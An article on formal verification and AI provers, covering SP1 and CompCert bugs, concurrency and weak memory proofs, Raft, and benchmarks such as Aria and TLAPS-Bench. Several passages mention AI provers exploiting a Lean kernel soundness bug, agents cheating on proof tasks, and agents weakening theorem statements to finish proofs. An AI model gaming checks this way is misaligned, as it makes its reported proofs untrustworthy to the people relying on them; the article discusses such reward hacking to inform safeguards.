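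SP1 had a real bug in its implementation of JALR, an instruction that adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the lowest bit to zero. Given a sum of 4,097, a RISC-V processor jumps to 4,096, but SP1 crashed and produced no certificate. The Lean theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, which excluded the inputs that SP1 got wrong.

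Ordinary testing found the bug. SP1 failed two of the 64 tests in the relevant official RISC-V suite, one for JALR and the other for an instruction it had never implemented. Gunton points out that the bug was outside the scope of the proofs, which were meant to show that SP1 never certifies an incorrect run, not that it can certify every correct one. An attacker might have used the bug to halt the system but not to fake a result. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

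The bug prompted Alex Hicks to audit the remaining theorems with an AI agent. The agent listed every theorem with its assumptions and judged whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V standard. The audit found the vacuous theorem and the wrong load sizes, which Gunton thinks a manual review of the assumptions would have missed.

To make this kind of review easier, Gunton recommends having a few theorems about the whole system, because readers struggle to work out what dozens of small ones establish together. Each of SP1's theorems covered a single instruction, and combining them into a statement about a whole run depended on parts that nobody had verified, as Succinct acknowledged in its announcement. Gunton also recommends recording exactly which version of the code and of the standard the theorems are about.

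### Errors outside the theorem

The two CompCert bugs would have been harder to find by reading theorems one at a time. According to Böhme, the first was in the compiler's value analysis, which works out what values a variable can have. The specification did not cover programs compiled from several source files, which is how people build nearly all large C programs. A reviewer would have had to compare the theorem with the way people use compilers to notice the gap. The second bug, which the false axiom had hidden, was in a helper function and could make a compiled program compute a different result from its source. Axioms are worth testing because they often describe something testable.

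Fuzzing can find errors of this kind even in a program with good proofs. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the results of 105 million fuzzing runs of a verified program written in Lean. The testers found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime that Lean programs depend on.

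The checker itself can also be wrong. In August 2026 Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, to which Xena refers. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and since anything follows from a falsehood, it could in principle be used to prove any theorem. In practice, it affects only proofs that exploit the flaw. A person is unlikely to do that by accident, but an AI prover searching for anything the kernel will accept might, and AI agents have cheated on proof tasks in other ways. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk, though it would not have caught the problems with SP1's theorems, which even a perfect kernel would have accepted. The bug is a reason to use a second checker, but little reason to doubt Lean proofs in general.

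### Properties with and without a specification

Reviewing a specification is easier when somebody else has already written it. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from those specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, whereas "every voter can only vote once" applies to voting software. People need to define a universal property only once, which is why Anthropic could prove much the same theorem about 123 libraries.

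Another ready source for the specification is a published standard, such as the RISC-V manual or the one for zlib compression, or an existing program. A team that rewrites a C library in Rust can try to prove that the two give the same output for every input, and nobody has to write down what that output should be. The Rust version would then have the old library's bugs too, which some customers will want because their own software depends on them.

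Other properties, such as an app's ease of use, have no ready mathematical specification. A designer could prove that every setting is at most three taps away, but people might still never find the one they need.

Fairness has the opposite problem, because it has several definitions and they conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only 20 of 100 in another, and a bank can predict perfectly who will. If it lends to exactly those people, it makes no errors about either group but approves 50% of one and 20% of the other. It can't have equal approval rates without making errors. A prover could verify that a system meets either definition, but choosing between them is a moral and political decision.

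*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues that most systems are more like these cases than like a compiler. People basically know how to verify GCC, a very large C compiler, though doing so would be extremely expensive. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what it should do. On this view, the well-known successes of verification (compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small kernels) are unrepresentative, because their intended behavior is mathematically simple, widely agreed and stable over time.

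The essay's main example is PDF. The format has a well-maintained standard, but a large share of real PDF files don't quite conform to it. People blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of the format. By Galois's own account, the specification neither matches what existing readers do nor settles what they should do.

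Clients are often no clearer about their own systems. When Galois found that a system didn't match its documents, a typical answer was that the mismatch didn't matter or that the design had changed six months earlier. When Galois asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, clients often said they had never considered the situation.

The argument is convincing about complete specifications but much weaker against partial ones. Proving that a PDF reader never writes outside its own memory doesn't require defining a PDF, and many serious attacks depend on memory errors. Probably no one will prove that the reader displays each page as the document's author intended.

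Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, make the related argument that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling. Both companies sell this kind of work and so have an interest in making the argument, but the measurements that Tolmach and Klaus collect support it. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, and 89.5% of its translations compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, researchers asked AI models for formal models of real distributed systems. The results scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When asked to model one particular program, Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the protocol that the program implements. These results all predate October 2026, and newer AI systems may well do better.

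### Finding bugs without a specification

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) gives some idea of how well AI can work out what code is meant to do. It is about logic bugs, in which software breaks one of the often unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so fuzzers usually can't detect them.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. They gave the model the source code from before each fix. In blind trials the model had to infer the rule that the code broke, and in informed trials the researchers supplied that rule. The model had three runs per bug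 and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. It got credit for a bug if any of those inputs produced different results in the faulty and corrected versions.

The team compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and investigates whatever looks suspicious. In an informal correctness proof, it argues, without a proof checker, that the code is correct. The other two methods combine the model with a fuzzer or with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values to work out which inputs cause it to take which paths.

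| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

In the last entry, the model noticed 13 bugs while reading the code for the informed symbolic-execution trial, but the engine confirmed only two.

The model found nearly every bug when it was given the rule that the bug broke, but about half at best without it. That fits the view that knowing what the code should do is the harder part. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose each rule knowing which bug had broken it, so the rule also hinted at where the bug was. A full specification of SQLite would contain a huge number of rules, most of which the code satisfies.

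AI models are also getting better at inferring the rules. Pogorelec reports that in blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All 21 bugs were public, so some may have appeared in the models' training data. That doubt doesn't apply to the previously undisclosed bugs that the researchers found in a separate round, in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Caliptra security hardware project and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

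### What AI can draft and what people have to decide

AI systems can already write useful first drafts of specifications, as one did for the Signal proofs. But the error rates above are too high for anyone to use such drafts without reading them, and Tolmach and Klaus warn that rewarding an agent for finishing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. It is safer for people to approve the theorem first and then prevent the prover from changing it.

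AI is probably more useful as a critic, because a criticism is often easy to check. If a model reports that a theorem's conditions contradict each other, it can prove the contradiction, and if it reports that a specification is too weak, it can produce an incorrect program that satisfies it. An ideal prover would be very good at both. Hicks's audit of SP1 shows that current systems can find serious errors. An AI critic's report of no errors is much less reliable. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for Rust programs.

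Neither a draft nor a criticism of a specification settles what people want. An AI system can point out that a specification allows customers of the same age to change places and ask whether that matters. It can also guess the answer from documents, tests and how similar software behaves, and for routine questions the guess will usually be good. But if the client has never thought about the question, there is no existing answer to guess, and somebody with the authority has to decide. Somebody with authority also has to decide whether to accept an assumption, such as that compilers will never produce a certain jump, because somebody will have to bear the consequences if it turns out to be false.

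Even a small component can require several such decisions. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before proving anything about it, people have to decide whether requests for memory can fail, which operations happen in a single step, and whether they care only about memory errors or also about the order in which items leave. If items should leave in the order they arrived, someone must also define that order for items that two threads add at the same time.

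## Programs with several threads

A *thread* is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program and shares their memory. The large 2026 proofs about whole binaries cover only single-threaded programs. When a program has several threads, the operating system and the processor determine which thread's step comes next, so the program can behave differently on the same input. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, the number of ways to choose 10 of the 20 positions for the first thread's steps. Three such threads can interleave in about 5.55 trillion ways. A test run covers one of these orders, and repeating the test may cover the same one.

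### A lost update

Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter c that starts at 0. The instruction looks like a single step, but it usually involves a read and then a write:

```
n = c
c = n + 1
```

Each thread has its own n. If one thread runs both lines before the other starts, c ends at 2. If both threads read c before either writes to it, both read 0 and write 1, so one increment is lost. This happens in four of the six possible orders. In a real program the two lines take a few nanoseconds, so the threads may overlap too rarely for years of testing to reveal the bug.

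The usual fix uses a processor instruction called compare-and-exchange, which writes the new value only if c still equals n. The instruction is *atomic*, meaning that no other thread can act partway through it. If c no longer equals n, the thread reads c again and retries. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) uses a counter of this kind as its first example.

### Proof without listing the orders

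The proof that the repaired counter ends at 2 uses two variables, a and b, that exist only in the proof. The variable a is 0 until the first thread's exchange succeeds and 1 afterwards, and b does the same for the second thread. The invariant is c = a + b. Reads and failed exchanges change none of these variables. A successful exchange raises c and either a or b by 1. Every step therefore preserves the invariant, whichever thread takes it and whatever happened before. When both threads have finished, a and b are both 1, so c is 2.

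The proof checks each kind of step once, and a third thread would only add a third variable. The same proof fails for the faulty counter at the write, because c may no longer equal n.

In a large program, an invariant about all of memory would be unmanageable, since any step of any thread might break it. *Separation logic* addresses this by tracking which thread owns which memory. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. Suppose one thread owns the first part and changes it so that P′ holds, while another owns the second and changes it so that Q′ holds. Running them together then turns P ∗ Q into P′ ∗ Q′, whatever the order of their steps.

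Memory that threads share needs an invariant. A thread may assume the invariant holds just before an atomic step and must ensure it holds again just after. No other thread can read the state in between.

Iris, first released in 2015, is a widely used framework for such proofs. It was built in Rocq, and de Medeiros and colleagues have reimplemented nearly all of it in Lean. Its best-known application is RustBelt, a proof that Rust's type system keeps programs safe even though parts of the standard library use code that the compiler can't check.

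The shared queue in the previous section also needs a definition of arrival order for items that two threads add at the same time. The standard answer is *linearizability*. *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* (Zhang, Gregersen and Tassarotti, 2026) defines it by assigning each operation a linearization point, a moment between its call and its return. A history of calls and returns is linearizable if these points can be chosen so that running the operations one at a time, in the order of their points, would give the same results. If two threads' additions to a queue overlap, either item may count as first, but if one addition returns before the other begins, its item must leave the queue first.

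Finding the linearization points can be difficult. In the Herlihy-Wing queue, a thread that adds an item first reserves the next slot in an array and later stores the item there. A thread that removes an item scans the slots from the beginning and takes the first item it finds. Suppose thread A reserves slot 1, then thread B reserves slot 2, stores its item and returns. Whether B's item came before A's still depends on whether A fills slot 1 before a removing thread looks there. Proofs can handle this with *prophecy variables*, which hold values the program will produce later.

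Zhang and colleagues proved that for every linearizable data structure, Iris can derive a specification that lets other proofs treat each operation as a single atomic step. So if a prover fails to derive this specification for a linearizable structure, the cause isn't a missing rule in the logic. But somebody still has to prove that the structure is linearizable, and the theorem is about HeapLang, a small language that comes with Iris in which threads simply interleave.

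### Results that no interleaving explains

All the arguments so far assume *sequential consistency*, in which threads take their steps one at a time and each read returns the latest write. Modern processors don't work this way. The simplest demonstration is the store-buffering test, in which x and y both start at 0:

| First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | y = 1 |
| read y | read x |

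In any interleaving, at least one thread reads 1. Each thread ends with a read, so the last of the four steps is a read, and both writes have happened by then. But *x86-TSO*, by Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, explains that both threads can read 0 on x86 processors. Each processor puts its writes in a queue, called a store buffer, and carries on without waiting for them to reach memory, so both reads can happen before either write arrives. Such behaviour is called *weak memory*.

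Dekker's algorithm, a classic method of preventing two threads from running the same piece of code at once, relies on this pattern. Each thread sets its own flag to 1, then enters only if it reads 0 from the other thread's flag. If both read 0, both enter. A proof that assumed interleaving would be valid, but the program could still fail on an ordinary PC. Programmers can prevent the failure with a fence, an instruction that makes a thread wait until its store buffer is empty.

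Any proof about such code needs an accurate model of the processor's memory. Sewell and colleagues found that the manufacturers' descriptions were ambiguous and sometimes wrong. Intel's rules of August 2007 excluded a result that an Intel Core 2 Duo could produce, and the formal model the team had already built from those rules had the same error. The rules were also too permissive in another case, allowing two threads to see two independent writes in opposite orders. The team never observed this on real processors, and some Java implementations appeared to depend on it never happening.

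If a model excludes real behaviour, it can be possible to prove a faulty program correct, as with the network reads earlier. If a model allows all real behaviour plus some that cannot occur, its proofs are sound, but some correct programs become unprovable.

The replacement, x86-TSO, gives each thread a first-in, first-out store buffer. A thread reads its own most recent buffered write to a location if there is one, and otherwise reads from shared memory. The model covers typical user code and most kernel code, but not self-modifying code or code that changes page tables.

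Most programmers can ignore weak memory effects, because a program whose threads use locks to prevent unsynchronised access to shared data behaves as though memory were sequentially consistent. Atig, Bouajjani and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Verification Problem for Weak Memory Models* that this guarantee doesn't help the people who write the locks, or the many fast libraries and garbage collectors that avoid locks.

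### Values out of thin air

A proof about C or C++ source code needs a model of the language's memory as well, and here experts have disagreed for decades about what the right model is. The dispute concerns *relaxed* accesses, the fastest kind of shared access in C++, which put almost no constraint on the order of reads and writes to different variables. In this program x and y again start at 0, and r1 and r2 are private to their threads:

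| First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|
| r1 = x | r2 = y |
| y = r1 | x = r2 |

The program contains no number except 0, so all four variables should end at 0. But the formal rules of C++ also allow all four to end at 42. Each thread can read 42 from the other's write and copy it, so every read returns a value that was written. Stern, McKenney and colleagues, in *How to Avoid OOTA Without Really Trying*, know of no real C++ implementation that produces such "out of thin air" values. A prover still can't establish even that x stays at 0 if the rules allow it to become 42.

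The C++ standard says that implementations should avoid values that depend circularly on their own computation, but it doesn't define "depend". Boehm (2019), in *Out-of-thin-air, revisited, again*, called the wording "excessively vague". A definition must distinguish the program above from one whose second thread has "x = 42" as its last line. In that version, all four variables may legitimately end at 42, because the compiler or processor can move the write ahead of the read.

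Stern and colleagues show why this is hard with a small example:

```
if x > 0: y = 42
else:     y = 42
```

The write to y appears to depend on x, but a compiler may notice that both branches do the same thing and remove the test, which removes the dependence. Whether one value depends on another can also vary from run to run. For example, in z = x·y, changing x affects z only when y isn't 0.

Another remedy would be to make every relaxed read finish before any later write. That takes extra instructions on some processors, which would slow programs down to prevent something nobody has seen. Other researchers have proposed more precise rules, but C++ implementers have not accepted them.

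In June 2026, the C++ standards committee voted a later version of Stern's paper into C++29. *C++ Lifetime-End Pointer-Zap and OOTA Progress* (2026) explains the argument. Executing an instruction and sending a value between threads both take time, so on a physical machine a value can't arrive before the computation that produces it. A conventional compiler therefore never produces values out of thin air if it keeps its optimisations of relaxed accesses within certain limits. Nobody can yet prove that every production compiler stays within those limits, though none is known to exceed them.

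This does not help formal verification tools whose models have no notion of time. C and Rust also lack that assurance. According to the survey *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025), the latest C reference allows a form of the behaviour in theory, with a note that no compiler should implement it.

The choice of rule can affect whether people see real bugs. *Episodic Loops* (2026) examines RCU, a technique for letting threads read shared data while another thread replaces it. It compares rival rules for excluding thin-air values and concludes that the C++ specification hides erroneous program behaviour because it disregards the effects of optimisation. An ideal prover could work with any of these rules but couldn't determine which one C++ should have.

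### What no procedure can decide

Even an ideal prover can't find a proof that doesn't exist or is too long to check. Several theorems about threads show where this happens for reachability, the question of whether any run of a program reaches a given bad state.

The easiest case is a program with a fixed number of *finite-state* threads (each has finitely many possible states) and sequentially consistent memory. Reachability is then decidable, because a procedure can explore every combination of states. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the size of the program, but the known methods can take exponential time.

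Procedure calls change this if they can nest without limit. *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* (Ramalingam, 2000) proves that no algorithm can analyse every such program exactly while both matching each return to the right call and respecting the order that synchronisation imposes on threads. This holds even for the simplest analysis problems. The reason is that each thread has a stack of unfinished calls, and two unlimited stacks that coordinate can simulate a Turing machine.

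Tools handle this by approximating. *Static Analysis of Multithreaded Recursive Programs Communicating via Rendez-vous* (2019) considers a larger set of runs that includes all the real ones, which can prove a program safe but may raise false alarms. Alternatively, a tool can limit the number of context switches, where one thread stops and another continues. Reachability is then decidable, but the result does not cover runs with more switches. *Bounded Underapproximations* (2008) gives a family of two-thread programs for which no single limit is enough.

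Atig and colleagues studied finite-state threads with x86-style store buffers. They put no limit on the buffers' length, because a general algorithm has to work for buffers of any size. Reachability is still decidable, but its complexity is non-primitive recursive, which means the worst-case running time grows faster than even a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the program. If the processor can also delay reads past later reads and writes, reachability becomes undecidable unless the number of reads outstanding at once is limited.

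*Release-acquire* memory is a common model for fast concurrent code. When one thread reads a value that another wrote, it also sees every write that the other thread had made or seen before writing that value. *Verification of Programs under the Release-Acquire Semantics* (Abdulla, Arora et al., 2019) proved that reachability is undecidable in this model even for finite-state programs. The proof uses read-modify-write operations, such as compare-and-exchange, and holds even for runs with only four contexts, or uninterrupted turns by one thread. *On the Decidability of Verification under Release/Acquire* (Conrado and Pavlogiannis, 2026) proved that reachability remains undecidable with only plain reads and writes.

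Both proofs turn a word puzzle, Post's correspondence problem, into a program. The goal of the puzzle is to find a sequence of positions that spells the same string from two lists of words. With the lists (ba, aa) and (aba, a), the sequence 2, 1 works, because aa + ba and a + aba both spell "aaba". No procedure can solve every such puzzle. In the program, some threads guess a solution and write it out one letter at a time, and others check that the two strings and the two sequences of positions agree. All the threads can finish only if the puzzle has a solution, so a procedure for reachability would also solve the puzzle.

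| Threads and memory | Can a procedure decide reachability? |
|---|---|
| Finite-state, sequentially consistent | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited nesting of calls, with synchronisation | No |
| Finite-state, x86-style, unlimited store buffers | Yes, but non-primitive recursive |
| Finite-state, release-acquire | No |
| Finite-state, release-acquire, with limits on context switches and read-modify-writes | Yes |

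A separate result in the SPLASH 2021 conference programme shows that release-acquire reachability is also decidable for programs in which threads never race to write the same location. Many real programs meet this condition.

Like Rice's theorem, the negative results concern procedures that must handle every program of some kind, but they also imply limits on proofs. Suppose every safe program for x86-style memory had a checkable proof of at most exponential length in the program's size. A procedure could then decide reachability by trying all proofs up to that length, in far less time than the minimum that Atig and colleagues established. So some fairly small programs are safe but have no proof short enough to check. For release-acquire memory, any sound proof system leaves some safe finite-state programs with no proof at all. The programs used to prove these theorems encode puzzles, though,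 and do not resemble ordinary queues or locks.

### The Aria study

Until 2026, AI provers had mostly worked on single-threaded programs and ordinary data types. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel) tested how well AI could write proofs in Iris, where a single lemma can take an expert days. The paper's system, Aria, combines Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, with programs that check its work.

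The researchers deleted the proof of each lemma but left its statement, the surrounding definitions and the libraries it used. The agent wrote a new proof using any approach it chose, without access to the internet or the project's version history. If Rocq rejected the proof, the agent received the error and the remaining goal, and could retry up to 30 times. Other checks stopped the agent from adding axioms, leaving gaps, or dropping or changing the lemma.

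Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris. It proved 79.2% of them on the first attempt, and the hardest needed 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas from RustBelt's verification of Rust libraries, including two kinds of lock (Mutex and RwLock) and Arc, which lets threads share ownership of data.

This is strong evidence that AI can carry out difficult proofs about concurrency once people have set them up. But the 4,257 core lemmas are mostly about the logic itself, and only the other 217 are about real libraries. People had also chosen the definitions, divided the work into lemmas and put them in a workable order. Much of the creative work in a concurrency proof is choosing the invariant and the proof-only variables. Where the original experts had written these into definitions, Aria could reuse them.

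The model may also have seen the original proofs in training, because Iris is a public project. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still reuse the idea of a proof from its training data. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean, and it proved all of them, but Rocq proofs of the corresponding results already existed. A better test would be a new concurrent data structure, for which the prover had only the code and a specification. Kan and colleagues name writing specifications as a natural next step.

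### Progress, deadlock and deadlines

A typical Iris proof doesn't show that a program finishes. Zhang and colleagues call a program safe if no thread gets stuck with no valid next step and any final result is correct, so a program that runs forever can be safe. Linearizability doesn't guarantee termination either, because it constrains the results of operations without requiring them to return.

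*Deadlock* occurs when threads wait for each other in a circle. Suppose one thread takes lock 1 and then requests lock 2, while another takes lock 2 and then requests lock 1. If each gets its first lock, neither can continue. Freedom from deadlock is a safety property because a finite run can show the circle. It needs its own specification, because a deadlocked program can count as safe under the definition above. This happens when waiting threads repeatedly test the lock, so that each always has a valid next step.

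Proving that threads cannot deadlock over locks is simple if the locks are numbered and every thread must take them in increasing order. A thread then only ever waits for a lock with a higher number than any it holds. A deadlock would need a circle of threads, each waiting for a lock held by the next. The lock numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and yet return to the first, which is impossible.

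Even without deadlock, one thread can wait forever. In the repaired counter, an exchange fails only if another thread has changed c, so some thread always makes progress, but one thread's exchange could in principle fail every time. Proving that every thread eventually finishes is a liveness problem. The proof must assume that the scheduler keeps giving each thread a turn and, on weak memory, that each buffered write eventually reaches the other threads. Atig and colleagues showed that liveness is also harder in theory. With unlimited x86-style buffers, no procedure can decide whether a program can return to a given state infinitely often, although one can decide whether the program can reach that state at all. Iris is still used mostly for safety properties, but de Medeiros and colleagues note that several projects have extended it to liveness.

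Real-time systems must meet deadlines as well as make progress. For example, a brake controller may have to respond within 5 milliseconds. A deadline is technically a safety property, since a run that misses it fails at a definite moment, but the model must include time. Suppose a thread has 2 milliseconds of its own work and needs a lock that three other threads may each hold for up to 1 millisecond at a time. If threads get the lock in order of arrival, this thread waits at most 3 milliseconds and finishes within 5. If waiting threads can get the lock in any order, the others could keep taking it first, so the wait has no limit.

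That calculation is easy, but justifying the figures of 1 and 2 milliseconds is hard. They depend on caches, interrupts and competition for memory. None of these appear in a model like x86-TSO, which describes the values a read may return but not how long the read takes.

### What an ideal prover would leave open

An ideal prover would probably make verifying ordinary locks, queues and counters routine. It could find the invariants, proof-only variables and linearization points that now take experts days to find. If a program was wrong, it could return an order of steps that makes the program fail. If a program had no proof of reasonable length, its programmers could usually redesign it, for example by replacing a lock-free structure with a lock.

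The unsettled rules of C, C++ and Rust would remain a problem for proofs about source code that uses relaxed accesses. Proofs about compiled programs could avoid this problem, because they need only the processor's memory model, and real processors don't produce values out of thin air.

People would also have to decide how many lost updates and how much reordering they can accept. Programmers sometimes let a statistics counter lose updates because the repaired version is slower, and some applications can let items leave a queue slightly out of order to run faster. The faulty counter at the start of this section is a bug if it counts money, but may be good enough for counting visits to a web page.

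## Protocols that run across many machines

A replicated service keeps the same data on several servers, usually three or five, so it can keep running when one fails. The servers have to apply the same commands in the same order, or their copies will differ. A *consensus protocol* is a set of rules for agreeing on that order. In Raft, the most widely used one, the servers elect a leader, which decides the order.

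Servers interleave their steps just as threads do, but they share no memory. A server gets information about the others only through messages, and it can't distinguish a silent server that has crashed from one that is slow.

### Choosing a fault model

Verifying such a service starts with a *fault model*, which lists the failures the protocol must survive. In Raft's fault model, a server may stop at any time and restart later with its disk intact, and the network may lose, delay, duplicate or reorder messages. But every server follows the protocol, and no message arrives altered. Bhandari (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing*, also counts storage corruption among the faults that a consensus protocol should tolerate. A *Byzantine* fault model lets some servers behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different servers.

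### One leader per term

Raft divides time into numbered *terms*. To become leader, a server starts a new term and requests votes from the others. Each server votes at most once per term, and a candidate becomes leader when a majority has voted for it. The safety property is that no term has two leaders.

TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's language for describing systems as state machines. In TLA+, one term of an election among five servers could look like this:

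```
Vote(v, c) ==
    /\ votedFor[v] = None
    /\ votedFor' = [votedFor EXCEPT ![v] = c]
    /\ UNCHANGED leaders

Lead(c) ==
    /\ Cardinality({v \in Server : votedFor[v] = c}) >= 3
    /\ leaders' = leaders \union {c}
    /\ UNCHANGED votedFor
```

Each definition is an *action*, a kind of step the system can take. The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. A server v that has not voted may vote for c, and c may join the set of leaders once at least three servers have voted for it. At the start, no server has voted and there are no leaders.

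"There is at most one leader" is true in every state the protocol reaches, but it is not an inductive invariant. Suppose A is the only leader, but three servers have voted for B. The property holds in this state, but the next step can make B a leader too. To rule out this state, the proof also needs the fact that every leader has at least three votes. `Vote` preserves that fact because only a server that has not voted can vote, so no candidate loses a vote. `Lead` preserves it because it requires three votes.

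Two leaders would need at least six votes between them, but there are only five servers, so at least one server would have voted for both. That is impossible because each server's `votedFor` holds only one value. In general, any two majorities of the same group share at least one member.

The argument depends on the fault model. If C votes for A, crashes and loses its record of the vote, it can then vote for D. A and D are then both leaders, A with votes from A, B and C, and D with votes from C, D and E. Raft servers therefore save each vote to disk before sending it. A Byzantine server could vote twice without crashing, so Byzantine protocols need larger overlaps between winning groups. If there are four servers, at most one is faulty, and a leader needs three votes, then any two winning groups share at least two servers, and at least one of those is not faulty.

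### Going from three servers to five

Two majorities are guaranteed to overlap only if every server counts them in the same group. Suppose an operator adds servers D and E to a group of A, B and C by telling each server to switch to the new list. C gets the message first. A and B still use the list of three, so A can win an election with its own vote and B's. C uses the list of five and can win the same term with votes from C, D and E. The term then has two leaders even though no server voted twice, because the two majorities have no member in common.

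Raft avoids this with an intermediate stage in which every decision needs separate majorities of the old and new groups. Another method is to add one server at a time. When a group grows from three servers to four, a majority is two in the old group and three in the new one. These add up to more than four, so the two majorities must share at least one server. When it grows from four to five, both majorities are three, which add up to more than five, so they must also overlap.

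### Why progress needs assumptions

The election argument doesn't depend on timing, so it holds however slow the network is. Proving that the servers eventually elect a leader is harder. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one server may crash. This is true even if the network eventually delivers every message and the servers only have to agree on 0 or 1.

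The proof has two steps. The first shows that both outcomes are possible from at least one set of starting values. Suppose servers that all start with 0 must choose 0, and servers that all start with 1 must choose 1. If every set of starting values had a fixed outcome, then changing the values from 0 to 1 one server at a time would flip the outcome at some server. But that server may crash before sending anything, and then the others can't tell the two starts apart, so the outcome can't differ. The second and harder step shows that from any undecided state, the network can deliver any given message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the outcome undecided. By repeating this forever, the network delivers every message and the servers never decide.

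Raft servers wait for a random time before standing for election, which makes endless ties very unlikely. A TLA+ model has no probabilities, so it still allows a run in which five servers split their votes two, two and one in every term. A liveness proof has to exclude such runs with an assumption, such as that from some moment on, messages among a majority arrive within a fixed time and the servers wait longer than that before starting another election. If the network breaks the assumption for an hour, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing about that hour. An ideal prover could look for the weakest sufficient assumption, but it would still need one, because the liveness claim is false without it.

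Many liveness proofs assume *fairness* instead of explicit time limits. Weak fairness means that if an action stays possible, it eventually happens. This is enough to prove that a waiting message gets delivered, but not that machines reach consensus, because the 1985 impossibility proof holds even when the network delivers every message.

Some designs also make safety depend on timing. One example is a *lease*, which is a lock that expires. Suppose a program holds a 10-second lease, checks at second 9 that it is still valid, pauses for three seconds and then writes. By then another program may hold the lease and be writing too. Brooker (2026), in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, points out that leases prevent two programs from acting at the same time only if each acts soon enough after checking. The lock library Brooker describes also offers a write that needs no clock,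 because the data store accepts it only if the writer still holds the lock.

Progress can also fail because of load. Metadata's *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition* (2026) models a server that can handle three requests per round and receives at most two new ones. Clients resend any request that gets no answer within two rounds. If a shock leaves a long queue, the resent requests take up capacity, and the system can fail to recover after the shock ends. A proof that the server keeps up under normal conditions doesn't cover this case, because the shock pushes the system outside them.

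### Finding invariants with AI

A model checker could easily explore the five-server election above, because there are at most 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of votes. Real protocols have logs, messages and terms that can grow without limit, so engineers check small cases, such as three servers and a few terms. Helwer (2026) writes in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* that checking small cases used to give perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort, but that AI provers had changed that tradeoff by the summer of 2026.

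As with threads, finding the invariant is the hard part. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for two-phase commit, a protocol by which several machines all commit a transaction or all abort it. A model checker tested each proposal and returned a counterexample. After 44 attempts the model ran out of time. Its proposals had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but a single wrong clause invalidates the whole invariant, and the counterexample doesn't show which clause is wrong. One frequent mistake was the claim that the machines can't all have voted yes if the coordinator tells them to abort, when in fact a machine can vote yes and then crash.

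Cao and colleagues then had a conventional algorithm pick out one bad state at a time and asked the model only for a clause that excludes it. This took 171 seconds and two calls to the model. The method found invariants for small cases of all 29 protocols they tried. They then proved in TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, that the invariants hold for any number of machines.

### TLAPS-Bench

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed in November 2026 and is a much harder test. It contains 265 properties to prove, called targets, from 95 TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. An AI agent gets the specification and the property and has to find the invariants and lemmas itself, whereas in the Aria study of Iris proofs, people had already divided the work into lemmas.

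Agents could already prove most of the easier targets, including versions of Paxos, the classic consensus protocol, and Byzantine Paxos. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by a member of the team, expresses amazement at this. The published evaluation covers the 70 hardest targets, from 12 specifications. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of them (44.3%) in at least one of three runs, at a total cost of about $329. GPT-6 Astra proved 30, including four that Sol did not, so the two together proved half. Sol's results were very uneven:

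| Specifications | Safety | Liveness | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus and replication (six) | 10 of 45 | none set | none set |
| FLASH, which keeps processor caches consistent | 7 of 7 | 8 of 8 | none set |
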